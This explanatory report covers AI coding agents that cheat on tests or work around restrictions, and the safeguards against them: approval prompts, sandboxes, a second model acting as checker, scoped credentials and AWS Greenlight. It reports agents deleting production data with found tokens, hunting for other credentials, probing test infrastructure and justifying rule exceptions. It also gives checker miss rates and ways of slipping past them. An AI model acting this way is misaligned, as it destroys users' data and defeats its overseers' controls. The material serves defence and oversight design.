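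An average score can also hide a weakness in one scenario. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would also score 0.8%. A company whose daily work resembled that scenario would have a serious problem with the best-scoring model.

GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was the second most likely to attempt an attack in AISI's scenarios. OpenAI may have fixed the problem between versions, or the two tests may measure different tendencies. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that small shortcuts are a sign of problems in more important work. Anthropic research mentioned by InternetUA gives this view some support, since models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

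Working in groups could make the rates worse. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents who saw it cheated. A company that runs many agents on one code base would therefore need to both reject cheats and remove them from the shared record. Something similar happened in AISI's incident, when agents picked up accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

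Users have also reported misbehaviour outside tests. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has published 3,607 such reports, most of them describing minor or negligible harm. A language model labelled 622 of them as destructive actions, 237 as unauthorised access and 49 as misuse of credentials. Nobody has verified the reports, and the totals, like other incident counts, don't give a failure rate.

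### Whether training can make an agent stop

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there are no results yet. It plans for a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

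Evidence from other companies suggests that training can make a large difference. Gray Swan's rates vary almost eightyfold between models that do similar work, and nothing suggests that the models at the bottom are too weak to follow rules. The fall from 60% to almost zero in AISI's scenarios also supports this, even if the models' awareness of the test explains part of it.

Telling a model the rule in its prompt is a weaker version of the same idea. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges, with and without instructions not to cheat. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's own infrastructure, because closing off one shortcut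 led some agents to look for a more invasive one.

Microsoft's rule, to fail rather than work around a restriction, also requires the model to recognise the restriction. Mythos 5 correctly answered questions about the limits of its task, then justified an exception. At PocketOS, by contrast, no message told the agent that it must not use the token. An agent could follow Microsoft's rule faithfully and still make the same mistake if it thought the mismatch was a fault and that it could use the token to fix it.

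A stricter rule might require an agent to stop whenever a credential fails or a system refuses access, and to use only credentials that someone has given it for the task. This would leave less to the model's judgement, but it would also make agents more annoying to work with, since many refusals come from expired logins and typing errors. The extra interruptions seem worth it for work that can reach production.

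Developers would also have to reward agents for stopping when they can't finish a task within the rules. Most coding benchmarks give credit only for finished tasks, and InfraBench gave full marks to an attempt that disabled a security feature. A useful test would give an agent a routine task that it can't finish within the rules, leave a working access token in an unrelated file, and count a clear report of the problem as success. The test should resemble ordinary work so that the agent is less likely to suspect it's being tested.

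A perfect score on such a test would still leave some doubt. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs. If those runs were independent and typical of real work, the true rate of such attempts could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, an agent that met 1,000 restrictions a month might work around ten of them, and the damage would depend on which systems it could access.

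## From approving each action to enforced limits, 2025 to 2026

Companies that give agents access to production also need ways to stop bad actions without relying on the agents' judgement. The simplest is to require a person to approve each action.

### Approval prompts and why people stop reading them

When a model requests a tool call, the harness checks it against a list of actions that need no permission. If the action isn't on the list, the harness displays it and waits for the programmer, who can allow it once, allow all similar actions from then on, or refuse. The harness reports a refusal to the model. Claude Code's original default was to ask before every file edit and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. These requests made it impractical to start a large task and walk away.

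Claude Code users approve nearly every action they are asked about. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later rate of 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a careful person would approve most of them too. However, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with only 3% of individual actions. They may have rejected some plans as a matter of taste, but they were at least reading the plans.

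To test people's attention directly, Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. They coded in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

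Programmers may be more careful with their company's database than the testers were, because the testers had none of their own code at risk. But the low stakes don't easily explain the decline during a session, because the stakes stayed the same throughout.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned approval prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. Others had written exceptions that were broader than they looked. For example, a rule that allows any command beginning with `python` permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or call a cloud provider.

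### How long agents work alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how much freedom people gave agents before auto mode. It measured the length of *turns*, which run from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The growth was steady across model releases, so users' habits and product changes probably contributed along with better models.

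New users let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That works when an agent is slowly going in the wrong direction, but not when a single call does the harm, as in the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

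Anthropic also had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its public interface. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared to be irreversible. Claude judged each call without seeing the rest of the task or the customer's own systems, and some of the calls may have been simulations. Whether an action is reversible can also depend on information outside the call, such as whether a backup exists.

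In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic found that people used the tool for an average of 20 hours a week. Few people could read every command carefully for that long.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox makes most approval prompts unnecessary. The operating system blocks any attempt to open files outside the project folder or to contact a network address that isn't on an approved list, so the agent can run thousands of commands without stopping for approval. A sandbox that blocked Railway's interface would have prevented the PocketOS agent from deleting the database, even after it found the token.

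The agent can still destroy anything inside the sandbox, for example by running `git clean -fdx` in the project folder. Anthropic describes its own sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. To work on the online shop, for example, an agent might need exceptions to download packages, connect to a test database and call a payment provider's test service, and each exception weakens the sandbox.

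### A second model as the approver

Claude Code's *auto mode* replaces the person at the prompt with another model. Anthropic describes these steps:

1. The harness immediately allows actions that only read information, and edits inside the project folder, which the programmer can review with Git.
2. It sends everything else, including shell commands and web requests, to a separate checking model. This model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools.
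3. The checker gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the first answer is to block, the checker considers the action again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the session.

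Hiding the agent's explanations from the checker prevents the agent from persuading it to make a bad decision. Such a checker would not have received Mythos 5's argument that the people it was attacking were simulated. Hiding the tool results keeps most injected instructions from reaching the checker. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

One behaviour that Anthropic built auto mode to block closely resembles the PocketOS incident. After a login error, an agent began searching environment variables and settings files for other tokens. In another case, when someone at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control, but auto mode blocked it.

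On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a later version that extends the default to every plan. It also explains that a project's own settings files can't turn on auto mode or switch off the prompts, so opening a stranger's project can't lower a programmer's protection.

### What the miss rate means

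Anthropic has published several error rates. The first three in this table come from an early version whose checker ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Test | Size | Checker's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
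| Dangerous commands shown to the paid testers | 1,053 | Missed 11% |
| Invented attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company | Not stated | Missed 7%, down from 12% before improvements |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary work because it comes from actions Claude had really tried to take. At that rate, the checker would let through 1,700 of 10,000 risky actions. The estimate is rough because it is based on only nine misses out of 52 actions. The true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%, or about 900 to 3,000 misses per 10,000.

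The share of blocks that are false alarms depends on how rare risky actions are. If one action in a thousand is risky, ten million actions would include 10,000 risky ones. The checker would correctly block 8,300 of them, but it would also block about 40,000 harmless actions, or 0.4% of the harmless total. Roughly five blocks in six would therefore be mistakes. Most would cause little disruption, because the agent can usually try another way.

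Being able to try again also gives an agent more chances to get a dangerous action past the checker. If an agent tried the same harmful action in three different ways, each with an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 43%. The checker's mistakes are probably not independent, so the real figure could be lower.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the early checker identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to a *force-push*, which overwrites the branch's history on the shared server.

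The checker did much better than the paid testers. At the testers' rate, people would miss about 8,600 of 10,000 dangerous commands. Adding people to the checker would have helped very little. Auto mode alone caught 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only six that it allowed, which would have raised the total to 943.

Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their mode, and people who do riskier work may prefer to approve each action themselves.

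Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test indirect prompt injection. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against newer Claude models in auto mode, but this is weak evidence for auto mode because only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The results for a competitor, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, are more informative. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's own automatic reviewer, so the reviewer appears to have stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

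### Rules that nobody wrote down

Automatic checkers do much worse when an action is wrong only because of a rule they haven't seen. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 128 routine tasks, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. An answer key defined which items the agent could touch. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The key allowed it to delete only that user's files, but the user didn't mention this limit. The agent tried to delete another person's files, and the checker approved it.

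Claude Code's checker approved 54% of such out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's 80% and Codex's 93%. Claude Code's checker also blocked 37% of the actions that the key allowed. The checkers blocked permitted and forbidden actions at similar rates, so they showed no clear sign of being able to tell the two apart on these tasks.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues then resubmitted the same actions, with and without a sentence stating which environment, owner and component the task covered. The repeated decisions differed slightly from the first ones.

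| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With the scope stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With the scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Using a stronger checking model did not reliably help. Codex and Qwen Code made about as many mistakes as before. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused all the requests that needed a second check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

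These results are consistent with Anthropic's 89% success rate with the testers' commands. Those commands were clearly dangerous, but deleting old files is dangerous only if the files belong to someone else. A person approving their own agent's work usually knows whose files they meant, so an attentive person has an advantage over any checker in such cases.

Stating the scope improved the agents as well as the checkers. In 384 new runs with the extra sentence, no agent attempted an out-of-scope action. Adding such a sentence takes little effort, but the researchers already knew the correct answers and could write exactly the right one, while a team has to think of the rule beforehand. A model also still has to interpret the sentence. A credential that can delete only one person's files would enforce the same rule without interpretation.

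For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves.

### Limits that don't depend on a model

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat advanced models as insider risks, according to The Next Web. He compared a model to any powerful insider who might make a mistake or come under someone else's control, and argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop the model mid-task.

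Comparing agents to employees is useful because companies already know how to limit what one employee can do. They issue separate accounts, restrict access and require a second person for dangerous changes, without first deciding whether the employee is trustworthy. But agents act much faster than employees. A stop button can interrupt a two-hour migration, but a single call that deletes a database will almost always finish before anyone can press it, so the limit has to be in place before the call.

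| Limit | Error it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for each agent | The agent uses permissions that only its user needs | Mistakes within the agent's own permissions |
| Short-lived, narrow credentials | An agent or a thief uses an old key for another job | Misuse during the task |
| Read-only access by default | An investigation turns into an unplanned change | A wrong diagnosis or a leak of private data |
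| Deletion protection | One mistaken call deletes a database | The agent deletes the records inside it |
| Backups under another account | One action destroys both the data and its backups | An outage while the team restores the data |
| A plan that a program checks before applying it | A large change includes an unexpected deletion | Harm that the check doesn't cover |
| Staged release with automatic rollback | A faulty version reaches every customer | Damage to data that all versions share |

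Most of the other limits depend on the agent having its own identity. In the Kiro outage, Amazon's systems treated the agent as an extension of the engineer, so they couldn't give it fewer permissions. If the agent has its own account, the company can let the engineer delete an environment but stop the agent from doing so. The company can also tell from the logs which of them acted, and a rule that requires a person's approval can reject an approval from the agent. AWS introduced identities for agents in December 2026.

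With short-lived credentials, the agent requests a token at the start of a task, and the provider issues one that works for perhaps an hour and only for certain actions. The npm token that Cline failed to revoke still worked eight days later, when a one-hour token would have expired. At PocketOS, the token was not limited to certain actions.

Deletion protection prevents an agent from deleting a database but does not protect the data in it. The agent's role must not be able to turn this protection off. Even then, an agent with a database administrator's password can delete every order and leave the empty database in place. The orders can be restored from backups kept under another account, provided that the job that copies backups there can add them but not delete old ones.

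Terraform can export its plan in a format that other programs can read, so a short policy-check program can reject any plan that would delete a database. At DataTalks.Club, such a check would have caught the deletion that Grigorev overlooked. The pipeline should then apply the saved plan that passed the check, not a new one. The agent must not have the credential for applying plans itself, or it could skip the check.

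In a staged release, the pipeline first sends a small share of customers to the new version. Suppose the shop takes 100 orders a minute and a new version breaks the checkout completely. If 1% of customers get that version and the pipeline restores the old one after ten minutes, the shop loses about ten orders. If everyone gets it, the shop loses about 1,000. A staged release wouldn't help with the careless index build, because both versions use the same orders table.

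### How AWS Greenlight works

AWS released Greenlight, its rule-checking service, in preview on 1 December 2026. Mzekandaba reports that customers often tell Garman, the head of AWS, that a lack of trust keeps them from putting agents into production. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes the process:

1. Greenlight blocks every tool and network destination by default, and the team chooses which to allow.
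2. A language model drafts rules from material that the team selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls.
3. *Automated reasoning*, software that uses logic to work out what follows from a set of rules, looks for rules that conflict and for ways the agent could reach something outside its approved access.
4. The team sees which recorded calls and possible scenarios a proposed rule would block, and decides whether to accept it.
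5. The approved rules go to a gateway between the agent and its tools, or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox. The gateway or sandbox checks each call and blocks those that break a rule.
6. Greenlight later proposes updates based on the agent's recent activity, which the team again has to approve.

The checks run outside the agent's harness, so the agent can't edit the rules or make the gateway ignore them. AWS's AgentCore gateway already worked this way before Greenlight, blocking tool calls by default and allowing exceptions written in Cedar, a rule language that people can read and programs can analyse. Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), mentions a similar Microsoft toolkit from April and identifies three additions in Greenlight. It searches all the orders in which an agent could call its tools, allows rules that depend on what has already happened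 in a task, and finds permissions that are safe separately but dangerous together.

Rules about the order of actions must be written in a logic that can express "before" and "after", called a *temporal logic*. Byron Cook, who founded AWS's automated reasoning group, discussed with Software Engineering Daily (2026) using such a logic to specify agents' behaviour.

### One rule from English to enforcement

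Suppose the online shop writes this rule: "Agents may delete a database only in staging, and only after backing it up." A simplified formal version might be:

`allow delete(d) only if environment(d) = "staging" and backup(d) succeeded earlier in this task`

Greenlight would first compare this rule with the shop's other rules. An old procedure might require agents to delete any database that nobody has used for 30 days. If a production database has been idle that long, the old procedure requires agents to delete it but this rule forbids it, so the shop has to decide which one applies.

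The next step is to look for gaps in the rules. Suppose the shop also lets the agent edit the labels on its databases, including the one that marks a database as staging or production. The agent could then relabel the orders database as staging, back it up and delete it. The rules allow each of these three calls, but together the calls delete production data. The shop can fix this by forbidding the agent to change that label.

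Ordinary testing could easily miss this. An agent with 20 tools can make ten calls in about ten trillion sequences, even before counting the inputs to each call, and no team can test them all. Automated reasoning can instead prove that no permitted sequence ends with a deleted production database, or find one that does.

Once the shop approves the rules, the gateway applies them to each call. If the agent tries to delete the orders database, the gateway blocks the call because the database is in production. It does so whether the agent was careless, misunderstood the task or was following an attacker's instructions.

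The proof depends on some assumptions, which Dickson says AWS's documentation openly lists. Each could matter to the shop:

- Greenlight trusts what tools report. If the backup tool reports success after saving an empty file, the rule allows the deletion.
- It knows only the facts that a rule or tool call provides. If the agent itself fills in the environment, it can mistakenly write "staging" for a production database. The tool should look up the label instead.
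- A rule for one spelling doesn't cover another. If the shop had written a rule that forbids deletion when the label is "production", a database labelled "prod" would have no protection. The version above blocks it, because it allows only "staging".
- It checks only the gateway that the team names. An agent that can also open a shell with an administrator's key could call AWS directly.

The last assumption matters most. The PocketOS agent called Railway's interface directly, so the call might have bypassed a gateway for the agent's approved tools.

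### Whether the rules are right

According to IEEE Spectrum, André Platzer, a computer scientist who works on proving that physical systems such as trains and aircraft behave safely, has objected to this approach. He says that nobody can know that the translation from English into logic is correct, and that the specification itself may be wrong.

Even the shop's short rule is hard to translate because it is ambiguous. "After backing it up" might require a backup within the same task, as the formal version does, or it might allow last night's backup. "Delete a database" might or might not include emptying all its tables. The language model drafts the formal rule using one reading of each phrase, and automated reasoning then analyses that draft. No proof can show that the formula matches the English sentence, because the sentence doesn't have one exact meaning.

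The second objection would remain even if the translation were perfect. The rule lets an agent delete a staging database that a colleague is using, as long as it makes a backup first, and the shop may not have wanted to allow that.

Dickson similarly says that mathematics can prove a rulebook consistent but not correct. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells this kind of verification, so they have no reason to understate its value. By contrast, *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026), an article for AWS, advertises automated reasoning as controlling agents' actions with "full coverage". Automated reasoning can cover every case the formal rules describe, but not everything the company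 setting those rules meant.

AWS accepts part of the criticism for a related product that uses the same technique to check a model's answers. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the results depend on how well the customer defines the policy. AWS advertises the product as up to 99% accurate at recognising correct answers. Since the logical step shouldn't make mistakes, the remaining errors probably come from translating language into logic or from the policy itself.

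AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) describes links between the formal policy and the customer's original text, which help a reviewer compare the two and find such errors. Greenlight's preview of which past calls a rule would have blocked can also reveal them. Both features are forms of testing and review, so they can miss a case that nobody thinks to examine.

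A formal rule still has an advantage over a model's judgement because its errors are consistent, so correcting the rule once corrects every later decision. Rules that allow too much are more dangerous than rules that block too much, because people quickly complain when they can't do legitimate work, while a rule that allows a harmful deletion may go unnoticed until an agent carries one out.

Some instructions may never become useful formal rules. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst quoted by CBINEWS, contrasts a limit on refunds, which a program can check exactly, with an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers. Greenlight's early users have mostly described what they plan to do with it. Delta Air Lines, for example, wants to check that its agents follow the airline's policies. No results yet show how well the rules work in daily use.

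### What tighter limits cost

A limit that stops harmful actions can also stop useful ones. An agent with read-only access can't restart the shop's checkout at two in the morning, even if it has found the cause of the problem. In Anthropic's February study, 12% of the stops Claude made on its own were to ask for missing credentials or access, and another 11% were to get approval. If an agent stops for either reason just after the programmer goes to bed, it may do nothing until morning.

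Fewer interruptions seem to let people finish more. Anthropic reports that at companies that adopted auto mode, the people using it produced about 25% more pull requests. But these users chose auto mode, so they may already have been more productive, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure their quality.

Narrowing an agent's permissions sometimes has little effect on its work. Goel's agent still finished every task after he removed secrets it didn't need. Deciding what each agent needs may be the greater burden. Bellamkonda points out that security, legal and finance staff all have to agree on the rules. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that Garman told the consulting firms that work with AWS that customers "need your help" to introduce such tools.

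Asking for approval less often can save people time and improve their reviews. If an agent makes 200 tool calls during a task and a person spends ten seconds approving each one, the approvals take 33 minutes, and the testers' results suggest that the person would soon stop reading the requests. If only 0.8% of the calls are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, a harness that asked only about those would interrupt the person about twice. To do this safely, the team should decide in advance which tools and permissions can cause irreversible harm, because an agent that misunderstands an action may also misjudge whether it can be undone.

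Waiting for approval also does more harm with some actions than with others. If the shop's checkout is down and it normally takes 100 orders a minute, the shop could lose 1,500 orders during a 15-minute wait for approval to restart a server. It would probably lose far fewer from an unnecessary restart. By contrast, the shop loses almost nothing by waiting until morning to delete an old database, and could lose its entire order history if the agent deletes the wrong one. The shop could therefore let an agent restart servers and return to the previous release without approval, but give it no credential that can delete a production database.
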